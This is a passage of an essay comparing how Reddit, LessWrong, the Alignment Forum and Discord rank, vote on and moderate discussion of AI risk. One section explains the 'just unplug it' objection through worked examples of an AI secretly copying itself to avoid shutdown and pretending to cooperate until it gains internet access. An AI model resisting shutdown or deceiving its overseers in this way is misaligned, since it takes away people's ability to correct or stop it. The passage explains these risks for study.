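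The complaint about censorship also appears outside Reddit. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an argument by other researchers that alignment methods can also enable censorship and manipulation. "Alignment is censorship" can be a reasonable objection to how companies use those methods, though a LessWrong reader may take it for a misunderstanding.

People who feel close to a chatbot may also call it "aligned" when it seems in tune with them. This usage could cause confusion, though no one appears to have measured how common it is. Researchers have a related term, "socioaffective alignment", which Jha and colleagues class under social judiciousness. By that standard, a chatbot could have an excellent rapport with its user and still be misaligned, for example if it made a lonely person more isolated.

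### "We can just unplug it"

One of the most common objections to worries about advanced AI is that people can always turn it off. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a LessWrong post that replies to this objection, explains why newcomers find it natural. In everyday life computers aren't dangerous, and they have no arms or legs to hurt anyone with. Written out in full, the objection goes roughly like this:

1. Every AI system runs on machines that need electricity, and people control the supply.
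2. If a system starts to do serious harm, somebody will notice in time.
3. That person will be able and willing to turn it off.
4. So no AI system can do harm on a catastrophic scale.

Instrumental convergence challenges the second and third steps because it gives the system a reason to interfere with them. Suppose a company builds a system to discover medicines, and the system always takes the action that it expects to lead to the most medicines. It will find 100 if it keeps running and none if its operators turn it off now, and it estimates a 30% chance that they will. It could secretly copy itself to other computers, which would reduce the chance of being stopped to 10% but take enough time that it would find 5 fewer medicines. Copying itself would therefore raise the number of medicines it expects to find from 70 to 85.5.

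- If it does nothing, it can expect to find 0.7 × 100 = 70 medicines.
- If it copies itself, it can expect to find 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 medicines.

The system therefore copies itself, and the sums would be the same for cups of coffee or paperclips.

A less capable system might do better not to make copies of itself. Suppose its operators would probably catch it, so that trying raises the chance of being stopped to 80%. It can then expect only 0.2 × 95 = 19 medicines from the attempt, fewer than if it leaves things alone. The two options break even when the attempt carries about a 26% chance of being stopped. The same system, with the same goal, would thus behave well while it was weak and stop behaving well once it was strong enough. In a version of the story told on LessWrong, an AI pretends to cooperate until it gets access to the internet, then spreads copies of itself and pursues its real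 aim. Good behaviour in testing is weak evidence against that story, because an AI that was pretending to cooperate would also behave well in testing.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The system chooses actions by their expected effect on some future outcome. One that only follows fixed rules, or cares only about its next answer, might not reason this way.
- Being turned off would lead to a worse outcome by the system's own standard. This fails if the job is already finished, or if another system would carry on with it equally well.
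- The system knows that people might turn it off, and has some way of making that less likely at an acceptable cost.
- Its goal gives no weight to what its operators want.

Changing the last assumption can reverse the result. Suppose the system's goal is to do what its operators would want if they knew all the facts, and it expects them to use the switch only if its medicines would do harm, which it scores as −100. Leaving the switch alone has an expected score of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. Disabling it has an expected score of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−100) = 40, even with no penalty for doing so. This system has a reason to let people turn it off, because it can learn from their decision whether its medicines would do harm. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this idea in 2017 as the off-switch game. But someone would first have to solve the alignment problem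 to build a system that really has this goal.

The calculation also shows only that a system could have a motive to stay on. Someone who thinks we could simply unplug it can accept that and reply that wanting to stay on isn't the same as being able to. A full answer therefore has to explain how unplugging could fail in practice. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on LessWrong, lists properties that would make a system hard to turn off. One is speed, since a system might become powerful before anyone could react. Another is dependence, where people can't easily do without the system. The essay also asks who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug anything, but its author admits that this question is left largely undeveloped.

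In an explanation for general readers, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares future AI to social media and the internet, which nobody could now simply turn off. People can become dependent on a system in this way even if it has no goals. Aguirre also makes the argument from instrumental goals, and adds that current systems have shown such behaviour in the right circumstances. Including the analogy and the experiments is probably wise for a general audience, since they give readers who distrust thought experiments something to consider.

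Some experts, as well as lay people, think we could simply unplug a misbehaving AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. About 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average was 2.9 among academics, 2.7 in industry and 1.3 among AI safety researchers.

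Many of these experts didn't know the standard reply, instrumental convergence. Only 21% said they knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Experts who were more familiar with the field were less likely to think we could always turn AI off. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought so, compared with 41% of the rest.

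Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research may explain some of the doubts about AI risk. That is possible, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. Participants' views also barely changed after they read short texts, some of which argued that AI was dangerous. The safety researchers' average of 1.3 is a rough guide at best, because only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and at most about ten of those were safety researchers, many of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the survey.

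### How each community handles the exchange

On LessWrong, a newcomer who brings up unplugging an AI is likely to hear that people have long debated the idea. One newcomer posted an argument that stopping a superhuman AI might not be so hard, and the post ended with a negative score. A member explained why, encouraged the newcomer to keep writing, and said that stopping such a system would take more than throwing a bucket of water into the servers. The newcomer replied that simple things often turn off far more complicated ones, giving the example that a virus can kill a human.

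That was a good reply, because it shows that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee survival. But it doesn't show that people could *reliably* stop a system that was trying to prevent it, and the objection depends on that. The member's remark about the bucket of water didn't prove the opposite either, because it mostly asserted that better thinking gives enormous power.

People on LessWrong and in related online communities don't always argue from first principles. On a blog popular with many LessWrong readers, one commenter gave two reasons for believing that an AI would resist being turned off. The first was that Omohundro had said so, which the commenter admitted was an argument from authority. The second was an intuition that the AI would get 0 paperclips if it allowed itself to be turned off and about 10³³ if it didn't. With those numbers, even a tiny chance of success would justify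 resistance. But this assumes that resistance has no downside for the AI and that the AI cares only about paperclips.

On r/singularity, people may not consider the arguments for alignment if they have already dismissed those who make them. MistakeNotOk6203, who had wanted human-level AI as soon as possible, recalled thinking that the alignment people "just didn't get it". The user had heard of Yudkowsky and LessWrong, but had seen everyone else calling them doomers. This is one person's recollection, and the same person later wrote a long post on the subreddit itself urging others to take the risks seriously.

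People on r/openclaw have a more practical interest in off switches. They discuss what an agent may do, what limits it should have and how to undo its actions, all of which matter if an agent is about to delete the wrong files. Unplugging a home computer may be a good way to stop an agent running on it, but it is less clearly a good way to stop a system with copies elsewhere. People can't learn much about stopping such a system from their experience with agents at home.

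The anger on r/ChatGPT over the withdrawal of GPT-4o illustrates the point about dependence. OpenAI was able to withdraw the model, and the model did nothing to prevent this, but human users objected.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA like downloading models partly because nobody can then withdraw or change the copy on their own hard drives. Lee and colleagues report that members objected to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, because they thought its "kill switch" requirement was incompatible with releasing models openly. Some argued that enforcing a law against a model would be pointless once its weights were public. The unplugging objection starts from the premise that people control the electricity. That is still true of a model on thousands of home computers, but the control is divided among thousands of people.

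## How votes decide what is seen

People may upvote a comment because they think it is worth other people's time, agree with it, find it funny, or want to support the person who wrote it. Reddit has one pair of arrows for all of these reasons, so a joke about OpenAI and a careful correction can end up with the same score, and the score doesn't show why people voted. Reddit does discourage downvotes except on posts that are spam, off-topic, or otherwise improper, as Glenski and Weninger noted in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016).

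LessWrong asks members to upvote what they want to see more of, and in 2022 it added a second vote on comments for agreement. SaidIt, an alternative to Reddit, instead has one upvote for "insightful" and another for "fun". None of these sites has a separate vote for loyalty, so people who vote out of loyalty probably use whichever vote they think matters most.

### Reddit's equal votes

On Reddit everyone's vote counts the same, and a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Reddit published the code for its "hot" ranking, which combines this score with the post's age. Blender, a free 3D graphics project, hosts a modified copy that still includes the basic formula:

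rank = sign(s) × log₁₀(max(|s|, 1)) + t / 45,000

Here s is the score, and sign(s) is 1 if the score is positive, −1 if negative and 0 if zero. The time t is the number of seconds from a fixed moment in December 2005 to the post's publication. Newer posts therefore start with a higher ranking value, and a post's value doesn't fall as it ages.

Because of the logarithm, going from 10 votes to 100 helps a post as much as going from 1 to 10. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the score to rank level with one published 12.5 hours later. MIT ODL's *Sorting* gives the same rule in its notes on Reddit's code. In general, a post that is g hours older needs 10^(g/12.5) times the score. The table shows the score an older post needs to rank level with a newer one that has a score of 50.

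| Older by | Times the score | Score needed | Extra votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 60 | 10 |
| 6 hours | 3.0 | 151 | 101 |
| 12.5 hours | 10 | 500 | 450 |
| 24 hours | 83 | 4,159 | 4,109 |

On Reddit, a 24-hour-old post with a score of 1,000 ranks level with a new post that has a score of 12. In *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, Miller compared the site's ranking formula with a simple model of what readers get from a ranking, and found it close to ideal for someone who reloads the site every 5.4 hours. The formula suits people following the launch of a new chatbot. It works much less well for an argument that takes three days to answer properly, because by then the original post would need over 500,000 times the score of a new one to rank equally.

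Comments have a different default order, "best", which favours a high ratio of upvotes to downvotes. Reddit introduced it around 2009 to stop the earliest comments from staying at the top. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argued that it had failed to do so. Being early matters because popular posts can attract thousands of comments and Reddit showed only the top 200 unless a reader asked for more, at least when Glenski and Weninger did their research.

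Reddit has since made its rankings harder to work out, and the "hot" formula now explains only part of what people see there. In July 2014 Reddit stopped showing separate totals of upvotes and downvotes. It later added machine learning to the "best" order of the home feed in its mobile app, so two members of r/singularity may see different posts first. The older version already used a post's votes and age and the time a person spent in each community, according to a Reddit statement quoted by Social Media Today. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, notes that platforms have an incentive to promote whatever each user is most likely to engage with. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, audited Reddit's r/popular feed from outside because companies don't reveal what determines the order of such feeds.

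### LessWrong's weighted votes

LessWrong gives more weight to votes from members whose own posts and comments have earned more karma. Members can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down. The table shows most of the karma thresholds that jimrandomh lists in *Vote Strength*, a page last edited in April 2024.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
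| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The weight of a strong vote rises quickly with karma at first, then more slowly. A member needs 1,000 karma for a strong vote worth 6, and 25,000 for one worth 10. One of the site's developers guessed that only two or three members had a vote worth 10.

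Comments have an agreement vote beside the ordinary one, but posts don't. A reader can upvote a comment for its argument and still mark it as wrong. According to the manual for the EA Forum, a site about how to do the most good that runs on the same software, agreement votes don't affect karma or the order of comments. The votes are weighted, though, and one LessWrong member was baffled to find a comment at −10 for agreement after a single vote.

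For recent posts, LessWrong's FAQ gives the same ranking formula as Hacker News, a link-sharing forum popular with programmers. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) describes it as roughly votes divided by age, with the votes raised to a power below one and the age to a power above one. In one published version, a post with p points that is h hours old has this rank, before any penalties:

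rank = (p − 1)^0.8 / (h + 2)^1.8

With these numbers, a 14-hour-old post needs about 23 times the points of a 2-hour-old post to rank equally. Reddit's formula requires only 9 times the score for the same 12-hour gap, but that ratio stays the same however old the posts are. On Hacker News, the effect of the gap shrinks with age, so a post that is 10.5 days old needs only about 11% more points than one that is 10 days old. LessWrong may use different constants, but any formula of this form sorts older posts mainly by votes.

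Moderators, as well as votes, influence what LessWrong members read. They pick about three posts a week to feature on the front page and send to a mailing list, which had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. The team has also worked on automatic recommendations. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* says the team judged these partly by how often people clicked and partly by checking the results by hand.

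### The Alignment Forum's separate karma

Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so they have a score for each site. Anyone with a LessWrong account can change the LessWrong score, but only people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum can change the Alignment Forum score. When these people vote on LessWrong, both scores change. LessWrong shows the Alignment Forum score next to an omega symbol.

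The second score was meant to reflect what technical researchers think of a post, since a popular post's ordinary score may not reflect their views. When the team announced the beta version in 2018, one LessWrong member complained that it made status differences even more explicit and asked the team to at least hide the marks from people who didn't have them.

### One comment under both systems

Suppose somebody comments that people could always unplug a dangerous AI. Thirty newcomers upvote the comment because it expresses their own doubts. Six long-standing members, who have answered the same point many times, each give it the strongest downvote available. The totals below leave out the author's own vote and assume the newcomers have no karma.

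| Site and voters | Points up | Points down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 30 | 6 | +24 |
| LessWrong, if the six have 1,000 karma each | 30 | 36 | −6 |
| LessWrong, if the six have 10,000 karma each | 30 | 54 | −24 |

Reddit's vote totals help newcomers see what other newcomers find convincing, while LessWrong's help regulars skip arguments they have already read many times. LessWrong's totals don't help its newcomers, because low-scoring comments sink and collapse, which makes any good replies underneath harder to find. Repeated low scores can also limit how often a commenter may post.

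The result on LessWrong depends heavily on how the six vote. If each cast a normal downvote, worth 2 points, the comment would finish at +18. If they thought it was wrong but worth discussing, they could leave the ordinary score at +30 and vote only to disagree. On the Alignment Forum, the newcomers' votes wouldn't count.

### Whether the agreement vote changed anything

There seems to be no published study of whether the agreement vote made LessWrong members less likely to downvote views they reject. A before-and-after comparison would be difficult because LessWrong didn't record agreement separately until it introduced the vote. The team tried the feature on more than 15 threads before extending it to all new ones, and they thought it had worked as they hoped. They could have compared those threads with similar ones that lacked the feature, but they don't seem to have published that comparison.

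Members disagreed about whether a separate agreement vote would work. One expected karma and agreement scores to usually match and offered to bet on it. Another pointed out that agreement votes don't affect what people see, so anyone who wants to promote their own side still has a reason to use the karma vote. A third feared that people who disagreed would click a button instead of writing a reply.

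The feature also affected people in ways the team may not have intended. One prolific member, whose comment had +8 karma and −9 agreement, said those scores made them want to stop commenting on LessWrong altogether, which ordinary downvotes didn't. Someone else said they would be happy with that combination because it would mean they were adding a perspective people valued.

In the unplugging comment example, the agreement vote would help only if the six long-standing members used it instead of downvoting. Some people welcomed the option in their comments on the feature, but those comments don't show how often they use it that way.

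### Herding

People may also vote for something because others already have. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported a five-month experiment on an unnamed news site, in which they randomly gave some comments an artificial upvote and others an artificial downvote. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments.

When researchers gave a comment an artificial upvote, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but enough people corrected them with extra upvotes that they had no lasting effect on average. Upvotes led to herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or IT.

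The site listed comments by time, not score, so the upvoted comments didn't do better just because more people saw them. Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, also reports little evidence that the artificial votes drew in a different kind of voter. At least part of the effect seems to have come from people changing their opinion after seeing the score.

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. A program randomly gave an upvote, a downvote or nothing to each of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, then checked their scores four days later. Some of the results were the opposite of the earlier ones.

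| Artificial vote | 2013 study, comments | Reddit, posts | Reddit, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One upvote | +25% | +11% | No significant change in average |
| One downvote | No lasting change | −5% | −37% |

These are changes in the average final score, which depends heavily on a few very popular items because most posts finished with a score of 2 or less and most comments got no votes. An artificial upvote made a post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

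The most likely explanation for the difference is that votes on Reddit also change what people see. One downvote can push a new comment out of the 200 that Reddit displays, and people can't correct a vote on a comment they never see. Glenski and Weninger didn't record each comment's position in its thread, so they couldn't test this explanation. Whether or not it is right, an unlucky early downvote can do lasting harm to a reasonable comment on Reddit. Few people are likely to undo that harm, because only about 0.25% of daily visitors vote, according to a rough estimate in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015).

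The only herding experiment on LessWrong itself was small. In 2013 the writer Gwern Branwen used a second account to randomly upvote or downvote posts by eight authors who had agreed to take part, adding a short comment with a stock reason. A month later the upvoted and downvoted posts differed by about 10 karma, which wasn't statistically significant. TurnTrout argues in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* that this counts against a very strong herding effect but not a moderate one. The experiment also predates LessWrong's weighted votes. One early vote can now move a score by 9 or 10 points, whereas the votes in the herding studies moved it by one.

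LessWrong shows a comment's author, karma and agreement score above its text, so readers learn what others think before forming their own view. TurnTrout suggested hiding the scores for the first hour or moving them to the bottom. The site's lead developer replied that he reads perhaps a tenth of what he scrolls past and needs the scores to choose what to read. He also uses them to find and upvote comments that have been unfairly downvoted. Another member had tried hiding this information, but lost the motivation to read and turned it back on about a week later.

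Both sides have a point, because a score that helps people decide what to read also affects what they think of it. Hiding comment scores for an hour seems a reasonable compromise. The developer was open to this for comments but not for posts, which can lose most of their readers if their first few votes are negative.

### The dispute over weighted votes

The main argument for weighted votes is that they protect a site's standards as it grows. LessWrong's FAQ says that members who have earned the community's respect should have more influence than people who have just signed up. One of the site's developers argued that without weighting, whichever new users turn up when a post becomes popular will decide its score. The team also worried that giving every vote equal weight would reward clickbait and tribal posts, as it does on much of the internet.

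Much of the criticism comes from the EA Forum, which has a similar system. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that concentrated voting power makes groupthink worse, because a fairly small number of people can decide which comments others see. Its author had a vote worth 5 after fewer than a dozen posts. Comments are especially affected because they get few votes. On LessWrong's scale, for example, if four newcomers upvote a comment and one member with 10,000 karma strongly downvotes it, its score is −5.

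*Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* makes a different objection, that strong votes reward people for using them freely. A LessWrong member with 100 karma who uses a strong vote every time adds 3 points per vote, more than a member with 10,000 karma who always votes normally. LessWrong relies mostly on good faith and the small inconvenience of holding down a button to prevent this. Large votes are also less anonymous, because only a few members are likely to have caused a sudden 10-point drop in a score. One member with a powerful vote said this made them reluctant to use it.

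A third problem is that karma measures how much people write as well as how well they write. Someone can reach 10,000 karma with 200 comments that earn 50 points each or 2,000 that earn 5. Established members' votes also count for more, so the people they like gain influence faster. This is a good way to choose whom to trust if the established members are right about most things, but if they share a mistake, it gives the most influence to people who share it too.

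In 2025 an EA Forum user ran a poll on whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. One respondent thought voting power should increase with karma, but by less than it does now, and gave the example of a reasonable comment whose score would have been negative without their own strong upvote. A moderator replied that they usually agreed when voters pushed a post below zero, and that weighted votes helped make moderation manageable. A critic answered that the subreddit r/excel is about three times as active as the Forum and has only volunteer moderators.

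One participant suggested a compromise for deciding whether to hide a comment. At most a third of the votes on each side would count as strong, and hiding the comment would also require more downvotes than upvotes. In the unplugging example, only two of the six downvotes from members with 10,000 karma would then count for 9 points each, and the other four for 2 each. The total would be 30 − 18 − 8 = +4, so the comment would stay visible.

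That seems a better rule than simple equality or the present system. It keeps most of the protection against a rush of new users, the strongest reason for weighting votes, but stops a handful of members from hiding something most voters wanted to see. Neither side has much evidence. A moderator who agrees with most of the results may share the voters' blind spots, and critics naturally remember the cases that went wrong. It would be fairer to have people judge a sample of hidden comments without knowing their scores.

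### Discord

Most Discord channels avoid these problems because they don't rank messages by votes, so what people see depends mainly on when they look. Members can react to a message with emoji, which are counted underneath it, but the reactions don't move it up. Moderators can keep a message easy to find by pinning it or posting it in an announcements channel. Some servers also use a bot that copies any message with enough star reactions to a separate channel, which is the closest most servers come to a front page.

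The reactions are easier to interpret than Reddit's arrows, because a laughing face and a thumbs up mean different things. They also appear after the text, as TurnTrout wanted on LessWrong, though anyone can check who left them.

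## Who may post: moderation and entry

People or programs decide which posts readers can see and vote on, and Reddit and LessWrong do this in nearly opposite ways. On most subreddits, a post appears at once, and moderators remove it if it breaks a rule. A LessWrong team member reads every new user's first post or comment and must approve it before it appears on the main site.

A 2023 announcement, *[New] Rejected Content Section*, compares admitting every post with blocking bad ones. Admitting everything lets more people judge a post, which protects against a moderator's mistakes, but many readers then waste time on bad posts, which can also turn up in search results. Blocking bad posts spares readers but relies on moderators, who often disagree among themselves. Blocking a good post is also a harder mistake to notice than admitting a bad one, because readers can complain about a bad post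 that annoys them, but a blocked post has no readers to defend it.

### A first post on LessWrong

In 2023, LessWrong's moderators spent about 20 minutes a day reviewing about 20 posts and comments from fairly new users, or roughly a minute on each. A minute is not enough to carefully read a newcomer's 2,000-word post arguing, for example, that people could always unplug a dangerous AI, so a lot depends on the opening.

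In notes under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, an April 2023 announcement, a moderator advises newcomers to make the point of a post clear in about three sentences and compares a first post to an admissions essay. Long manifestos are more likely to fail, and so is fiction, because a moderator can't tell from a few paragraphs whether a story is any good. The standard in a draft guide, *[Feedback please] New User’s Guide to LessWrong*, is slightly less strict, since strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another.

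Posts about AI must meet a higher standard because there are so many of them. The moderator recommended an introductory FAQ on superintelligence and told newcomers to make sure they knew the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The moderator also suggested Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone and a response by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who disagrees with much of it.

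The same moderator suggested that people whose AI posts fell short do about 16 hours of background reading, then spend about four hours thinking about one question they couldn't yet answer and write up the result. Nobody checks whether newcomers have done this, but the moderator was content to lose people who had confused views and wouldn't put in the 20 hours.

A post arguing that an AI can simply be unplugged would probably be rejected. One member who commented on the draft rules cited that argument as one people had already spent hundreds or thousands of hours rebutting, but also wanted the rules to make clear that newcomers could still challenge basic assumptions. An essay on why instrumental convergence doesn't apply to systems like today's would have a much better chance than one that never mentions the concept.

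If the moderator rejects the post, they tick one or more standard reasons, and the newcomer receives a longer explanation of each. Both "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" and a failure to address earlier discussion would fit this post. The newcomer can message the team, raise the matter in a monthly open thread or write a post criticising the moderators' whole approach.

LessWrong also publishes the posts it rejects, usually with a reason. The team argued that this should make newcomers less afraid to post, since they can see how low the bar is and the worst outcome is feedback from a moderator instead of downvotes from a crowd. That is partly true, but the post is also publicly shown as rejected. One member who browsed the page of rejected posts when it opened reported that their eyes hurt and that they respected the moderators more.

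A snapshot of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from around June 2025 shows ten rejected posts. Moderators rejected seven under the rule against LLM-written work and another because it wasn't clearly written by a human. They found the other two "difficult to evaluate", and one of those described a system built on GPT. Several of the ten announced a new theory of consciousness, time or the economy. None looks like an ordinary sceptic's case against AI risk, but ten posts are far too few to show whether the filter also removes good dissent.

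The rejected comments were more varied. One offered materials from an AI safety course the writer had taught at Princeton, which seems unlikely to threaten the site's standards. Readers can find such cases on the public list, but only if they look for them.

### The influx of 2023

LessWrong already moderated newcomers, but the team became much stricter in April 2023. ChatGPT had been out for four months, and Yudkowsky had just published an article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide halt to the development of powerful AI. Many people came to LessWrong because of the article and other AI news. According to the April announcement, they seemed to share an interest in discussing AI more than a commitment to the site's way of arguing.

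The team announced two immediate changes. Members would need a minimum of somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points to vote, and comments from new users would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. The voting requirement matters because newcomers who vote can change what the site rewards even if they never write anything.

Some new arrivals called LessWrong's members a doomsday cult. The moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable first reaction from someone who had only seen the *TIME* article, since an extreme claim should make people suspicious. But so many people had already said it that repeating it added nothing, and anyone who wanted to stay would have to engage with the arguments.

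To explain the new standards, the moderator compared LessWrong with a university. Undergraduates can be there to learn without advancing their field, while graduate students and professors do original research. But this depends on "some barrier-to-entry", because a university doesn't accept everyone who applies. A draft FAQ for rejected users added that nobody is entitled to walk into a university and demand that people there host the conversation they want.

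The comparison with a university fits how LessWrong admits newcomers better than what happens to them afterward. A university picks applicants partly for what they might learn and then pays people to teach them, whereas LessWrong judges a newcomer on a finished piece of work. According to the draft FAQ, moderators couldn't have a long exchange with anyone they turned down. The closest equivalent to a first-year course was an open thread for basic questions about AI, where other members might answer.

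The moderator also said that a first post asking for help with depression would face extra scrutiny, and felt bad about that. The moderator explained that too many such posts had warped the community in the past, and that it didn't have the resources to help everyone. The moderator compared this to a university, which has counsellors but doesn't choose its students by who needs counselling. One member called this a shame because they had got a lot out of the site's self-help posts. The same post would not be unusual on r/ChatGPT, where stories of using the chatbot as a therapist are common.

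### Automatic rate limits

Newcomers who get past the review still can't post as much as they like. LessWrong's software limits how often they can write, depending on their karma. These were the basic limits in January 2025:

| Total karma | Comments | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 3 a day | 2 a week |
| Below 0 | 1 a day | 1 every two weeks |

The unplugging comment from the voting example finished at −6. If its author had started with no karma, they could now write only one comment a day and would need 11 more points to escape both limits. One member can also cause a newcomer to be limited, since a strong downvote from someone with 1,000 karma would take the newcomer from 5 karma to −1. The moderator who designed the limits admitted that they would sometimes be unfair to people posting in good faith, and compared them to a spam filter that occasionally catches real email.

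The original system also covered established members. It added up the karma from a person's last 20 posts and comments, and limited them to one comment a day if the total was −5 and at least four people had downvoted them. Members soon found problems with it. One pointed out that their last 20 comments went back months, so the limit could hardly be cooling down a heated exchange. The minimum number of downvoters was meant to stop one angry person from silencing another, but anybody who writes a lot collects a few downvoters even if most readers like their work. A single strong downvote could then be enough to trigger the limit. The team later restricted these extra limits to people whose total karma is negative.

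Under rate limits, a downvote that a reader intends as "this comment is overrated" may also stop the comment's author from replying until the next day. One member said they had become reluctant to strongly downvote anything except the worst crackpots, trolls and spam. Another member had privately told a few people about being limited, and some of them went back through years of the member's old posts, upvoting them. A moderator replied that this might be voter fraud, which the site could punish with a ban.

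### Membership of the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum is much harder to join than LessWrong. Its administrators accept very few applications and consult them when they next decide whom to invite, so an applicant may never get an answer. People usually join by writing about alignment on LessWrong, and they may eventually be invited if members or administrators often promote their work to the Forum. Several existing members should be excited about a candidate's work, even if the candidate does alignment research for a living.

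The Alignment Forum's bar for membership is high partly because members can promote other people's writing, which makes them more like a journal's editors than its authors. In practice, a few members do nearly all the promoting. One member said they had occasionally promoted a comment but never someone else's post.

In 2021 a doctoral student complained on LessWrong about the Alignment Forum's entry process. The student worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and had co-written a review of recent papers that included 70 summaries. The student had applied to the Forum three times without getting a reply. The other author was already a member and posted the review there, but the student couldn't reply to comments on it. At the time, nobody on the Forum's team was responsible for promoting people to membership.

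The student's main worry was how this would look to other academics. Many already thought of AI safety as a fringe subject. To respond to something on the Forum, they would have to post on a website about rationality and hope that somebody promoted their post. The student also thought the link with LessWrong could hurt AI safety if the subject ever became as politicised as climate change.

The site's lead administrator apologised and said the problem with replies was a bug. He agreed that the team should explain the system better but defended the high bar for membership. He said that almost all the researchers the team consulted about the Forum had said they wouldn't take part in an open one, because open forums are usually so bad. He argued that trial memberships would leave people angry when they ended, and that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff.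 The team had considered the student for membership and decided against it, though he conceded that they might have a blind spot about interpretability.

Much of the disagreement was about what to compare the Forum with. The administrator compared it with academic journals, which take months to publish a paper and rarely allow comments, whereas anyone can comment on a Forum post through LessWrong and get a reply the same day. The student compared it with conferences, where anyone can submit a paper and expect a decision. The administrator had the better case on ease of access. But few outsiders could have known about that access, and even one member, a researcher, said they hadn't thought of a LessWrong post as a submission to the Forum.

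In the same discussion, the administrator proposed a review queue on the Forum itself. By August 2021, non-members could submit work there directly and expect a decision in a few days. This made the entry route easier to find without loosening the membership requirements.

### The same post on Reddit

On r/singularity, the unplugging post would probably appear at once. It is on topic, and making an old argument isn't normally against the rules on Reddit. The subreddit's volunteer moderators are more likely to review a post after someone reports it than before anyone reads it.

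Many subreddits, however, use Automod, a program that checks each post against conditions the moderators have set, such as banned words or a minimum account age. If the newcomer had created an account that evening, Automod might remove the post before any human saw it. Moderators often keep the exact thresholds private so that spammers can't wait until their accounts qualify. Reddit can therefore be stricter with new accounts than LessWrong, where a person reads the post and usually gives a reason if they reject it.

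Reddit has criticised these filters. Stuff (2026) quotes the company's complaint that new users meet "invisible barriers like account age and karma thresholds" and unexplained removals. But the thresholds stop spammers and people who open a new account to get round a ban. In a safety report, Reddit counted more than 154 million posts and comments that moderators, administrators or the writers themselves had taken down, far more than volunteers could handle by hand.

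Automod also can't interpret what a post means, so it can't use the word "unplug" to distinguish a post claiming that we could unplug any AI from one explaining why we couldn't. In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, which uses LLMs to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a subreddit's rules. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Rules Hub will eventually replace the parts of Automod that enforce rules. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities. Rules Hub is optional, and moderators choose whether it removes posts or only flags them.

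Many moderators weren't impressed with Rules Hub. Scott reports in *Reddit mods*, a newsletter item on the dispute, that one moderator told the company that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. A Reddit vice-president admitted that the tool wasn't close to replacing Automod yet. If it improves, a subreddit could have something like LessWrong's first-post review without human reviewers, though an LLM would then decide what counts as a newcomer's mistake.

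r/ControlProblem shows what a subreddit can do with stricter written rules. Around the end of 2024, when it had nearly 22,000 subscribers, people unfamiliar with the control problem had to read at least one introduction before posting. The rule applied especially to posts "claiming to solve the Control Problem or dismissing it as a non-issue", which weren't welcome. The unplugging post would break that rule almost by definition.

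r/ControlProblem also once had a sort of entry test, with an automatic message telling people to complete a quick approval process before they commented. The written rules from around the end of 2024 don't mention it, and there seems to be no good evidence that it still applies. The reading rule is closer to LessWrong's advice about 16 hours of reading, because nobody can check whether people have followed it.

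Posts that were up on r/ControlProblem at the time suggest that moderators applied the rules gently. One person argued that an advanced AI would probably be aligned by default, since Microsoft's Copilot already understands that "don't be an ass" has nothing to do with donkeys, and a more intelligent system shouldn't misunderstand an order for paperclips. The post ended by asking, "What am I missing here?" The standard reply is that a system can understand what people want without having any goal of doing it, which follows from the orthogonality thesis. The writer could hope for an answer on r/ControlProblem, but a LessWrong moderator would probably have rejected this as a first post and pointed to some reading.

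r/LocalLLaMA would treat the unplugging post differently again. Its moderators might remove a general essay on AI risk as off-topic, however good its argument.

### LessWrong's rules on LLM-written text

Moderators used to learn something about a newcomer from 2,000 tidy words, but LLMs have made such text easy to produce. One LessWrong member described writing something yourself as a proof of work that LLMs have weakened or destroyed. This matters most on sites where moderators review submissions before publication, because they have to read every one.

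LessWrong adopted its first detailed rules in March 2025, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, and replaced most of them a year later in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The table shows the main changes.

| Use of an LLM | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
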